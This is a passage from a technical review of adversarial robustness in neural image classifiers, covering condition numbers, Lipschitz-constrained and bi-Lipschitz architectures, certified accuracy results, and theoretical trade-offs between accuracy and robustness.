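A condition number could also be useful as a warning, if it identified the images that need only a small perturbation. Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Adversarial Ink*, tested this on a network with one hidden layer of 100 units that classified MNIST digits with 97% accuracy. At each image x, they used the same condition number as Savostianova and colleagues:

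σ_max(J(x)) · ‖x‖ / ‖f(x)‖

They searched for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that would change the label of each of 1,000 correctly classified images. The attack approximates the network by its Jacobian, solves for the best perturbation, moves a tenth of the way and repeats this 30 times. They tried every wrong digit as a target and kept the smallest perturbation, measured as a proportion of the image's ℓ2 norm.

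Images with higher condition numbers tended to need smaller perturbations, with a correlation of −0.52. In a straight-line fit, the condition number would account for about 27% of the variation in perturbation size. Beerens and Higham call the relationship weak.

Beerens and Higham also designed attacks that change each pixel in proportion to its brightness. These attacks leave the black background untouched and change only the digit, so the result could pass for an uneven pen stroke. A condition number adapted to such changes had correlations of −0.33 and −0.34 with the sizes of two versions of the attack, which means it accounted for about 11% of the variation. They suggest that the linear approximation is less accurate here because the perturbations are larger.

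Another likely reason for the weak correlations is that the formula uses the length of the score vector, while the label depends on the margin. Suppose two images have the same length and the same Jacobian, but the first has scores (10, 9.9) and the second has scores (10, 0). The first image's margin is 100 times smaller, so it should be much easier to attack. But its score vector is longer, so its condition number is 29% lower. A more natural predictor would be the margin divided by the gain of the score difference, as in the exact formula for linear classifiers.

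The formula also doesn't contain σ_min, so any predictive power it has must come from σ_max, the length of the image and the size of the scores. The correlation is therefore no evidence that the ratio of σ_max to σ_min matters.

### Changing only the condition number

None of these experiments varies κ while keeping σ_max and the margins fixed, which would be necessary to find out whether κ itself affects robustness. The penalty used by Feng and colleagues acts directly on the size of the weights. CondLR recalculates the centre of its band during training, so σ_max can differ between networks with different limits on κ. Singh and colleagues report how κ changed, but not σ_max or the margins. The improvements could therefore have several explanations, including smaller gains, larger margins and more stable training.

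The linear classifiers with weight matrices B = ½[[1.01, −0.99], [−0.99, 1.01]] and the identity have condition numbers of 100 and 1, but they are equally robust. They also have the same σ_max and give every input the same margin.

A network could behave differently, since changing the small singular values of one layer affects what reaches the next. To test this, one could modify CondLR slightly by fixing the top of the band at 1 and varying the bottom, then compare the resulting networks under strong attacks on images with similar margins.

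### Lower condition numbers and undersensitivity

The reason to expect a lower κ to reduce undersensitivity is more direct. If σ_max stays the same, lowering κ means raising σ_min, so the layer responds more strongly in its weakest direction. Singh and colleagues moved an MNIST image of a 0 a distance of 20 along the direction of lowest gain. For comparison, an all-black image and an all-white one are 28 apart.

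Their ordinary fully connected network still labelled the result 0 with a confidence of 0.999, while the penalty-trained network's confidence fell to 0.105. Some of the altered pixels lay outside the range from black to white. After Singh and colleagues clipped them to that range, the confidences were 0.916 for the ordinary network and 0.454 for the penalty-trained one.

This is a demonstration on one image, with no test of whether people still saw it as a 0. The penalty also can't remove the null space. The network's first layer has 784 inputs and 256 units, so at least 528 independent input directions have no effect on its output, even if all its other gains are equal.

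## Can a network be built with both bounds guaranteed?

A guarantee has to come from the way the network is built, because a training penalty can make the network's gains smaller or more even but guarantees nothing about the finished network. Researchers can build networks with a known upper bound on the gain between any two inputs, and they can also give the hidden layers a lower bound above zero. A complete classifier can have only the upper bound, because it has fewer output scores than input dimensions.

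### Layers with a gain of at most 1

The product of the layers' largest singular values is always an upper bound on the network's gain, but for an ordinary network it can be thousands of times too high. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to make every layer 1-Lipschitz. Each layer's gain between any two inputs is then at most 1, so the whole network's gain is too.

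Spectral normalisation limits how much each weight matrix can amplify a change in its input by dividing the matrix by its largest singular value, which power iteration estimates during training. The resulting bound for the whole network is valid but can be loose, because one layer may shrink the changes that another preserves.

Orthogonal matrices avoid this slack. All their gains are exactly 1, and the product of several orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal. But it is difficult to keep a matrix orthogonal during training. One solution is to train an unrestricted square matrix θ and use the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ as the layer's weights, because this exponential is orthogonal for every θ. With two inputs, θ − θᵀ has the form [[0, −a], [a, 0]], and its exponential is a rotation by a radians.

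In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) update the orthogonal matrix directly, multiplying it by a small rotation at each step. They approximate this rotation to save computation, so errors build up. At the end of each pass through the training data, they use the SVD to replace the matrix with the nearest orthogonal matrix, UVᵀ.

Convolutional layers are harder to constrain. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter acting on a single grid of values, with opposite edges joined, preserves all distances only if one of its weights is 1 or −1 and the rest are zero. Such a filter can only shift the grid and perhaps flip the sign of its values. Their network, LipNeXt, therefore has no convolutions. It shifts some of its grids by one position and uses orthogonal matrices to mix values from different grids.

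The activations also affect the bounds. ReLU has a gain of at most 1, but it can reduce a change to zero. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) proposes GroupSort, which divides the hidden values into small groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, (1, 3, 5, 2) becomes (3, 1, 5, 2). Near any input without ties, GroupSort rearranges the values in a fixed way, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix and all its gains are 1.

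The function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the ReLU network that computes it has a product bound of 2. A GroupSort network can map x to (x, −x)/√2, sort this pair into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and multiply by the row (1, −1)/√2 to get |x|. Both weight matrices have a largest singular value of 1, so the product bound is exactly 1.

GroupSort does not provide a lower bound, however, since it maps both (1, 3) and (3, 1) to (3, 1). A network of square orthogonal layers and GroupSort has κ = 1 wherever its Jacobian exists, yet it can give identical outputs for different inputs. The same is true of LipNeXt's hidden blocks, which replace some values with their absolute values instead of sorting.

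### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

A certificate is a distance within which no perturbation can change a particular prediction. Suppose the score vector f is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, and the model predicts class i with a margin of M. As in a linear classifier, the lead over any other class changes by at most √2 times as much as the score vector, so a perturbation δ can reduce it by at most

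√2 · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖

Every lead is at least M to begin with, so class i stays ahead as long as

‖δ‖ < M / (√2 · L)

For example, suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives an image the scores (3.1, 2.6, 0.4). The margin is 0.5, and the certificate is 0.5/√2, or about 0.354. If L were 10, the same scores would give a certificate of about 0.035. Computing either certificate takes a single run of the network, without an attack or search.

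Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34, which corresponds to a certificate of about 0.24. The 1-Lipschitz network was therefore more robust at that image, even though its margin was 30 times smaller.

A certificate guarantees that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. It requires a true upper bound on L, but power iteration approaches the largest singular value from below. If its estimate were 5% too low in each of 20 layers, the real bound could be 2.8 times the assumed one, making every certificate too large by the same factor. Brau and colleagues mention Gram iteration as an alternative that approaches the value from above.

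Software errors can also invalidate certificates. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and colleagues exploited flaws in the code of an existing certification method. The program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test digits against perturbations of length 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded more often than would be possible if the certificates were valid.

### Why a limit of 1 does not restrict the decision boundary

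*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows that a 1-Lipschitz classifier can learn complex boundaries between classes. If a network g has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, then g/1,000 is 1-Lipschitz and ranks the classes in the same order for every input, so it has the same accuracy and the same adversarial examples. Its certificates are also the same, because the margin and the Lipschitz constant both shrink by a factor of 1,000.

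With two classes, an even better score is the signed distance f(x) from x to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. If two inputs x and y are on the same side, their distances to the boundary differ by at most ‖x − y‖, since one can go from x to y and then to the boundary point nearest to y. If they are on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances add up to at most ‖x − y‖. In both cases the gain is at most 1, however jagged the boundary is. The certificate is also exact, because |f(x)| is the distance to the nearest input with a different label.

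Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to fit the outline of a Koch snowflake, an almost fractal curve. Another 1-Lipschitz network reached 99.96% accuracy on photographs with random labels, which it could only do by memorising the labels. In regression, however, the limit does restrict what a network can learn, because a 1-Lipschitz model cannot learn a relationship with a gain of 2.

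The limit does affect training, because the cross-entropy loss depends on the size of the scores. An ordinary network can reduce its loss on correctly classified images by scaling up all its scores. Béthune and colleagues prove that if its training loss approaches zero, its Lipschitz constant must grow to infinity. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot keep scaling up its scores. If two images of different classes are a distance of 1 apart, the best it can do for both is to give them scores of 0.5 and −0.5, which the usual loss converts into a probability of only 62% for each correct class.

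The loss therefore still falls as margins widen on images that the network already classifies correctly, and training may sacrifice accuracy on difficult images to widen them. Multiplying the scores by a constant τ inside the loss changes this balance. With τ = 20, the same two scores give probabilities of 99.995%, so wider margins reduce the loss by almost nothing and training can focus on correcting errors. With a suitable loss setting, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10. Smaller values of τ favour larger certificates over accuracy.

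Another option is the hinge loss, max(0, √2·L·ε − M), where M is the lead of the correct class, which is negative if the network is wrong. This loss is zero once the image has a certificate of at least ε, so training is then driven only by images that don't yet have one.

### Adding a lower bound

A map is bi-Lipschitz if the gain between any two inputs has both an upper bound and a lower bound above zero. Residual blocks offer a simple way to build one. Suppose a block computes F(x) = x + g(x), and g has a Lipschitz constant of at most c, with c below 1. For two inputs x and y,

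F(x) − F(y) = (x − y) + (g(x) − g(y))

The second term is at most c times as long as the first. It can therefore lengthen the first term by at most a factor of 1 + c, or shorten it to no less than a factor of 1 − c:

(1 − c)‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − y‖

The lower bound holds even if g contains ReLU. For example, x − 0.9·ReLU(x) has a slope of 1 for negative x and 0.1 for positive x, so no two inputs share an output.

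Both bounds multiply when blocks are applied in sequence, and so does the ratio of the upper bound to the lower. This ratio is an upper limit on the condition number of the Jacobian at every input.

| c | Gain of one block | Gain of ten blocks | Highest possible ratio, ten blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ to 613 | 6 × 10¹² |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.001 to 58 | 59,049 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.35 to 2.6 | 7.4 |

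With c = 0.9, the lower bound is above zero but too small to be very useful. With c = 0.1, the bound is useful, but each block can do little more than slightly adjust its input.

These blocks are also invertible. To recover x from y = x + g(x), one can start with any guess and repeatedly replace it with y − g(guess). Each round multiplies the error by at most c, so reducing the error a hundredfold takes at most two rounds when c = 0.1 but can take 44 when c = 0.9.

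### Networks that are invertible only on paper

*Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) shows why an inverse without a useful lower bound can fail on a real computer. Many invertible networks use affine coupling blocks, which leave half of the values unchanged and use them to calculate how to scale and shift the other half. Because the unchanged half is still available afterwards, one can in theory undo the scaling and shifting exactly.

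In the paper's simplest example, each block multiplies a number by 0.1 and then adds 0.123456789. The inverse divides by 0.1 at each block, which multiplies any rounding error by 10. After about eight blocks in single precision, the differences between inputs have shrunk to no more than the rounding error. In general, if a network's gain is at least μ, its inverse can magnify a rounding error by up to 1/μ.

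Behrmann and colleagues tested Glow, a generative model built from coupling blocks, after training it on CIFAR-10. They converted images to Glow's internal values and back. The reconstruction worked for CIFAR-10 images but produced infinite values for 37% of a set of texture images and for every image of random noise. Residual Flow, a model built from residual blocks with a controlled Lipschitz constant, produced no infinite values on any of the eight datasets.

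They also trained invertible classifiers on CIFAR-10, with and without a penalty on the gains of the network and its inverse. The penalty estimates these gains from small random steps. Additive blocks shift values without scaling them.

| Blocks | Penalty | Standard accuracy | σ_min | σ_max | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | no | 89.7% | 0.061 | 4,400 | 72,000 |
| Additive | yes | 89.7% | 0.087 | 26 | 300 |
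| Affine | no | 89.1% | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² | 1,700 | 8.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Affine | yes | 89.5% | 0.096 | 15 | 160 |

Only the affine network without the penalty failed to reconstruct its inputs. Reducing its condition number by a factor of about five trillion hardly changed its standard accuracy. The experiment did not measure accuracy under attack. The penalty acts only near the training images, so, unlike a limit on c, it guarantees nothing about other inputs.

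### Keeping unusual inputs apart from familiar ones

A lower bound could also help a network detect unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs receives a photograph of a lorry. Its hidden layers may map the lorry to the same point as a typical dog, a failure called feature collapse, and then no later layer can distinguish the two.

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) argues that a model's uncertainty should depend on an input's distance from the training data as well as its distance from the decision boundary. A linear classifier uses only the distance from the boundary, so its confidence keeps growing as an input moves away from it, even when the input no longer resembles anything in the training set.

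*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the method, SNGP. It applies spectral normalisation to the hidden layers, which are residual blocks, and replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty is higher for hidden values far from those produced by the training data. The upper bound prevents the network from magnifying small differences between inputs too much, and the lower bound prevents it from collapsing large ones.

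The lower bound may not contribute much. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2024) points out that the image version of SNGP includes batch normalisation, which rescales hidden values and can break the limit on c, so any success of that version can't be credited to a guaranteed lower bound. Even a valid guarantee can be weak. With c = 0.95, four residual blocks have a lower bound of 0.05⁴, or about 0.000006, so two inputs a distance of 1 apart could be mapped to almost the same point.

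The bound also preserves the pixel distance between images, not their difference in meaning. Two photographs of the same dog in different light may be further apart than a photograph of a dog and one of a wolf. A network that preserves all these distances might treat an ordinary change of lighting as unfamiliar.

### Tighter two-sided bounds

The bounds 1 − c and 1 + c are often pessimistic because they allow for g cancelling part of x. For example, a block that computes x + 0.9·ReLU(x) has a gain between 1 and 1.9, but the general rule only guarantees a gain between 0.1 and 1.9. For ten such blocks, the general rule allows a ratio of 6 × 10¹², while the true ratio is at most 613.

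Wang and colleagues use this in BiLipNet. Each nonlinear layer computes F(x) = μx + H(x), where H is monotone, meaning that the change in its output never has a component pointing against the change in its input. For any two inputs, with Δx and ΔF as the changes in input and output,

ΔFᵀΔx ≥ μ‖Δx‖²

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left side is at most ‖ΔF‖‖Δx‖, so the gain is at least μ. The upper bound comes from the same kind of inequalities as LipSDP, which chooses one multiplier per hidden unit, but Wang and colleagues build these inequalities into the weights from the start. They separate the nonlinear layers with orthogonal ones, which can turn the hidden values in any direction without changing the ratio of the bounds.

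They compared BiLipNet with a version of SNGP without batch normalisation. Both networks have three bi-Lipschitz components, and each component has guaranteed bounds of (1 − c)⁴ and (1 + c)⁴. These are the standard accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| c | Ratio of bounds per component | SNGP | BiLipNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.3 million | 76.7% | 86.2% |
| 0.65 | 494 | 72.5% | 86.7% |
| 0.35 | 18.6 | 62.7% | 84.5% |

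BiLipNet with a ratio of 18.6 was more accurate than SNGP with a ratio of 2.3 million. SNGP's low accuracy under tight limits therefore came largely from its loose bounds, which restricted the network much more than necessary. BiLipNet also did better on images corrupted by noise, blur and similar effects, but Wang and colleagues did not report adversarial attacks on these classifiers.

### Why the final layer must give up the lower bound

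A CIFAR-10 classifier turns 3,072 input values into ten scores. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map of this kind gives identical scores to some pairs of distant inputs, so it cannot have a lower bound. A network can therefore guarantee the lower bound only before the first layer with fewer outputs than the image has values.

A network could keep the other 3,062 values as extra outputs, as Jacobsen and colleagues' invertible classifier does, and the complete map could then have both bounds. But the label would still depend on only ten of the outputs, which is why Jacobsen and colleagues could replace a picture's content without changing its scores. A lower bound on the hidden layers preserves the information that distinguishes two images, but the classifier may not use it.

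In regression with as many outputs as inputs, such as sharpening a photograph, a network can keep both bounds all the way to its output.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certificate of at least ε. Unlike accuracy under a particular attack, it can't exceed the true robust accuracy.

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier Lipschitz-based networks, including BRONet, which dates from 2025. All perturbation limits are in the ℓ2 norm. The figures in the last three columns are certified accuracies on CIFAR-10:

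| Network | Synthetic training images | Standard accuracy | ε = 36/255 | ε = 72/255 | ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Most of the improvement at the largest radius comes from the synthetic images. Adding them raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt at 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%. An older network called AOL reached 49.0% at that radius, better than LipNeXt without the synthetic images, but its standard accuracy was only 71.6%.

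These perturbations are very small. One of length 36/255 can change a single colour value by 36 brightness levels, or every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about two-thirds of a level. The RobustBench leaderboard's ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, about four times the largest radius in the table, so the certified figures are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's 73.71%.

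On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for two perturbation limits:

| Network | ε | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, with synthetic images | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet (earlier work) | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The gain is slight at the smaller radius, although LipNeXt did not use synthetic images here. The gain is much larger at ε = 1, but the network's answer is still both correct and certified for fewer than one image in four. Its standard accuracy is also far below the 71% of VGG-19, an ordinary network.

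Randomised smoothing is another way to obtain an upper bound, and it works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Brau and colleagues explain that the noise itself imposes a Lipschitz bound. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two leading classes have probabilities p_A and p_B, the certificate is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

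where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the certificate is about 0.64.

The true probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates them by running the classifier thousands of times or more per image. Hu and colleagues note that this leaves a small chance, usually below 0.1%, of certifying an image wrongly. They give no accuracies for smoothed classifiers, so LipNeXt's lead is only over other networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound.

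### Certificates for transformers

Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The main obstacle is self-attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. *LipShiFT* (2025) avoids this problem in a vision transformer by replacing self-attention with a 1-Lipschitz shift. LipNeXt also borrows ideas from transformers but leaves attention out, so neither network shows that attention can support large certified radii.

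For text, Newhouse and colleagues trained a transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 that reached 60% validation accuracy on the works of Shakespeare. Their larger model, trained on internet text, lost much of its accuracy when they kept its bound below 10. An ℓ2 certificate is hard to interpret for text because an attacker must change whole characters or words. Brau and colleagues describe work by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that instead measures distance by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. A single run of the network is then enough to certify how many such edits the prediction can withstand.

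## Must a robust model be less accurate?

Networks trained to resist attacks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. In experiments by Roth and colleagues, adversarial training lowered a network's standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.5% to 83.6%. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, and some may come from too little data, too small a network or a poor training method. For linear regression on Gaussian inputs, we can calculate the unavoidable part.

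### Adversarial risk in linear regression

Let the inputs x follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and let the correct output be y = w*ᵀx, possibly with normally distributed noise added. A linear model with weights w predicts wᵀx. Its standard risk, s², is its mean squared error on unaltered inputs. Its adversarial risk is its mean squared error when an attacker adds to every input the worst perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε.

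Suppose the model's error on one input is e = wᵀx − y. A perturbation δ changes the error to e + wᵀδ, and the attacker can make wᵀδ any number between −ε‖w‖ and ε‖w‖. The most harmful choice is the end of that range with the same sign as e, so the squared error becomes

(|e| + ε‖w‖)² = e² + 2ε‖w‖|e| + ε²‖w‖²

The error e has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s², so the average of e² is s² and the average of |e| is s√(2/π). Therefore

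adversarial risk = s² + 2ε‖w‖s√(2/π) + ε²‖w‖²

*Robust Linear Regression* (Scetbon and Dohmatob, 2023) proves a version of this formula for attacks in any norm. Under an ℓ∞ limit, for example, the ℓ1 norm of w replaces ‖w‖. As a matrix, w has a single row, and its only positive singular value is ‖w‖. The adversarial risk therefore depends only on the model's standard risk, its largest gain and ε.

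A robust model needs both s and ‖w‖ to be small, but accurate predictions may require large weights. Suppose there are two independent features with variances 1 and 0.01, the true weights are (1, 10), and there is no noise. The second feature has a standard deviation of only 0.1, but with a weight of 10 it contributes as much to the variance of y as the first. A model that ignores it has a standard risk of 1, half the variance of y. But if a model uses the true weights, an attacker can change its output by 1 by shifting the second feature by 0.1, one standard deviation.

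The table compares five sets of weights. The second and third rows are approximately the best linear models for each perturbation limit.

| Weights | Standard risk | Adversarial risk, ε = 0.1 | Adversarial risk, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 10), the true weights | 0 | 1.01 | 4.04 |
| (0.99, 5.26), best for ε = 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 2.18 |
| (0.86, 0.59), best for ε = 0.2 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.27 |
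| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The true weights still do better than a model that ignores the second feature at ε = 0.1, but they do worse than always predicting zero at ε = 0.2. The best model for ε = 0.2 uses the second feature only slightly and has a standard risk of 0.90, so robustness reduces accuracy in this problem.

Rescaling the second feature to variance 1 would reduce its weight to 1 but wouldn't help, because the attacker's shifts to that feature would also become ten times larger. The conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the data, unlike the compromise that a badly conditioned weight matrix creates. It would be milder if the inputs contained 100 exact copies of the second feature. The model could then give each copy a weight of 0.1 and make the same predictions with ‖w‖² = 2 instead of 101. At ε = 0.2, the adversarial risk would fall from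 4.04 to 0.08.

### The best compromise

Scetbon and Dohmatob cite a result by Xing and colleagues (2021) that the best linear model under an ℓ2 attack is always a ridge estimator. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the squared error. For independent features, it multiplies the true weight of a feature with variance v by

v / (v + λ)

Features with low variance therefore lose most of their weight. The best model for ε = 0.2 has λ ≈ 0.16, which shrinks the first weight by 14% and the second by 94%.

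The best λ depends on the true weights, but a second paper titled *Robust Linear Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023) proves that λ = ε² always gives an adversarial risk within a constant factor of the lowest possible. In the example, this rule gives a risk of 0.917 at ε = 0.1, almost exactly the minimum, and 1.41 at ε = 0.2, where the minimum is 1.27.

Dohmatob and Scetbon also use the rule to define a "free lunch" threshold, which is the standard risk of the ridge model with λ = ε². Limiting standard risk to any value at or above this threshold raises the lowest achievable adversarial risk by at most a constant factor. In the example, the threshold is 0.25 for ε = 0.1 and 0.64 for ε = 0.2.

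If the attack is weak enough and there is no noise, accuracy and robustness don't conflict at all. For independent features with variances v_i, the true weights have the lowest possible adversarial risk as long as

ε ≤ √(2/π) · ‖w*‖ / √(Σ w*_i²/v_i)

The limit is about 0.08 in the example. Without noise, moving away from the true weights increases s in proportion to the size of the move, so the middle term of the adversarial risk rises immediately. For small ε, this increase outweighs the benefit of a smaller ‖w‖. With noise, s is already above zero at the true weights, and a small move hardly changes it. Shrinking the weights slightly then always lowers the adversarial risk, so there is a trade-off for any ε above zero.

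### When the true weights or no model at all is nearly best

When all features have the same variance and there is no noise, intermediate models offer little advantage. Suppose every variance is 1, so that s = ‖w − w*‖. Scetbon and Dohmatob show that the simpler expression (s + ε‖w‖)² is never below the adversarial risk and exceeds it by at most about 11%. By the triangle inequality,

‖w − w*‖ + ε‖w‖ ≥ min(1, ε) · (‖w − w*‖ + ‖w‖) ≥ min(1, ε) · ‖w*‖

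Squaring the right side gives either ‖w*‖², the risk of always predicting zero, or ε²‖w*‖², the risk of the true weights. The better of these two models therefore has an adversarial risk at most 11% above the lowest possible. The better model is the true weights for ε below 1 and the zero model for ε above 1.

With unequal variances, a theorem by Scetbon and Dohmatob implies a similar guarantee with an extra factor, which for ℓ2 attacks and independent features is

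(Σ v_i w*_i²)(Σ w*_i²/v_i) / ‖w*‖⁴

This factor is close to 1 when the variances are similar. In the example, the variances differ by a factor of 100 and it is about 1.96, so the better of the two models is guaranteed to be within a factor of 2.2 of the best. The actual gap is largest at ε ≈ 0.14, where both models have a risk of 2 and the best linear model has a risk of about 1.13.

The gap can be much larger with more features. Scetbon and Dohmatob construct problems in which each feature has a lower variance than the one before, so the covariance matrix is very badly conditioned. As the number of features grows, the lowest possible adversarial risk approaches zero, but the risks of the true weights and the zero model do not. The benefit of the right compromise therefore depends on the condition number of the data's covariance matrix, even though the model has only one positive singular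 value.

### An exact trade-off curve

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) calculates the lowest adversarial risk that any linear model can achieve at each level of standard risk, assuming independent features with variance 1 and noisy outputs. Every model that achieves this minimum has the form w*/(1 + γ) for some γ ≥ 0, where w* is the vector of true weights, so these models differ only in how far they shrink w*.

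In their main example, ε is 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation equal to ‖w*‖. Their formulas give the following risks, in units of the noise variance:

| Shrinkage of the true weights | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 25% | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| 48% | 1.23 | 1.76 |

Further shrinkage increases both risks. Shrinking the weights by 25% achieves nearly 80% of the possible reduction in adversarial risk, with about a quarter of the increase in standard risk that the full reduction would bring. A model trained for the lowest adversarial risk may therefore lose more accuracy than the added robustness justifies.

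### A classification problem with an unavoidable trade-off

Tsipras and colleagues (2019) constructed a classification problem in which no highly accurate classifier can be robust. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. The other d features are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

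Each of these d features is only weakly correlated with the label, but their average predicts it reliably. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has a standard deviation of 0.01 and its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign predicts the label with 99.87% accuracy, compared with 95% for the first feature alone.

Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. Shifting each weak feature by −2ηy changes its mean from ηy to −ηy, so these features have the same distribution as they would for the other class. The attacker does not change the first feature.

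Consider an attacked input with label 1 whose first feature is correct. Its first feature is 1 and its other features are typical of label −1. Ordinary inputs with label −1 look exactly the same whenever their first feature is wrong. No classifier can distinguish the two, so each time it gets the attacked kind right, it must get the ordinary kind wrong. The attacked kind occurs with probability p among inputs with label 1, and the ordinary kind with probability 1 − p among inputs with label −1. Inputs with label −1 behave symmetrically, and the remaining cases have a more favourable ratio, so

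robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) · standard error

For p = 95%, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 99.87% has at most about 2.6%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% standard and robust accuracy, since a change of 0.06 can't turn 1 into −1.

The bound applies to every classifier, regardless of its size or training. As in the regression example, the most accurate model relies on information that a small perturbation can reverse. The construction shows that such problems exist, but it doesn't show that recognising photographs is one of them. In the construction, the two classes overlap, and the attack turns most inputs into ones that would more probably belong to the other class in ordinary data.

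### Splitting robust error in two

Another 2019 paper, by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues, introduced a training method called TRADES. It starts from the identity

robust error = standard error + boundary error

A model's boundary error is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but that some allowed perturbation would push across its decision boundary. The top-ranked CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a standard error of 6.32% and a boundary error of 19.97%. About three-quarters of its robust error therefore comes from images it classifies correctly when they are unperturbed.

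TRADES trains on the two parts separately, by minimising

L(f(x), y) + β · max over allowed δ of D(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term is the usual loss. In the second, D measures how much the predicted probabilities change under the worst perturbation, and β sets the weight of the term. The second term doesn't use the label y, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes the original paper as an analysis of the trade-off that also bounds the gap between robust and standard error.

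The identity holds for every classifier, but whether reducing one part must increase the other depends on the data. The TRADES paper gives a simple example. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly along a line, and the correct label alternates between neighbouring intervals of length ε. A classifier that labels every input correctly has no standard error, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary error, and both its standard and robust errors are 50%. If the intervals were much longer than 2ε, a perfect classifier would be robust except on inputs near the ends of an interval.

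### Are image classes far enough apart?

Yang and colleagues (2020) replied that images of different classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart. An attacker who moves an image by up to ε leaves it within ε of its own class and more than ε from every other class. A classifier that picks the nearest class therefore makes no mistakes, with or without an attack.

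This condition is easy to satisfy under the ℓ∞ norm. At the RobustBench limit of 8/255, two images are far enough apart if any colour value differs by more than 16 of the 256 brightness levels. Photographs of different objects nearly always differ by much more than that in at least one value. Yang and colleagues measured the distances in standard image collections and found that the classes were well separated. They concluded that current networks fall short because of how researchers train them, not because the task forces a trade-off.

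The argument shows that a good classifier exists, but not that training can find it. The nearest-class rule requires every possible image of each class, while a network learns from a limited sample. The measured separation also depends on the sample, because adding images can reduce the smallest distance between images of different classes but never increase it. The conclusion applies only to small perturbations, because a large enough perturbation in any norm can change the true label.

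Still, the separation between classes in sampled images is a good reason not to apply the bound of Tsipras and colleagues directly to image classifiers. In their model, the weak features have overlapping distributions, so the classes are not separated. If the separation of real images extends beyond the samples, the gap between standard and robust accuracy must have other causes.

### Too little data

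A robust classifier has to be right everywhere in a region around each test image, so it may need more training examples. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved that, for some simple classification problems, robust accuracy requires many more training examples than standard accuracy does.

Javanmard and colleagues studied how the amount of data affects linear regression by letting the number of training examples n and the number of weights p grow together at a fixed ratio. As n/p increases, the risks of adversarially trained models approach the optimal curve. More data therefore removes the excess risk from a small sample, but the trade-off remains.

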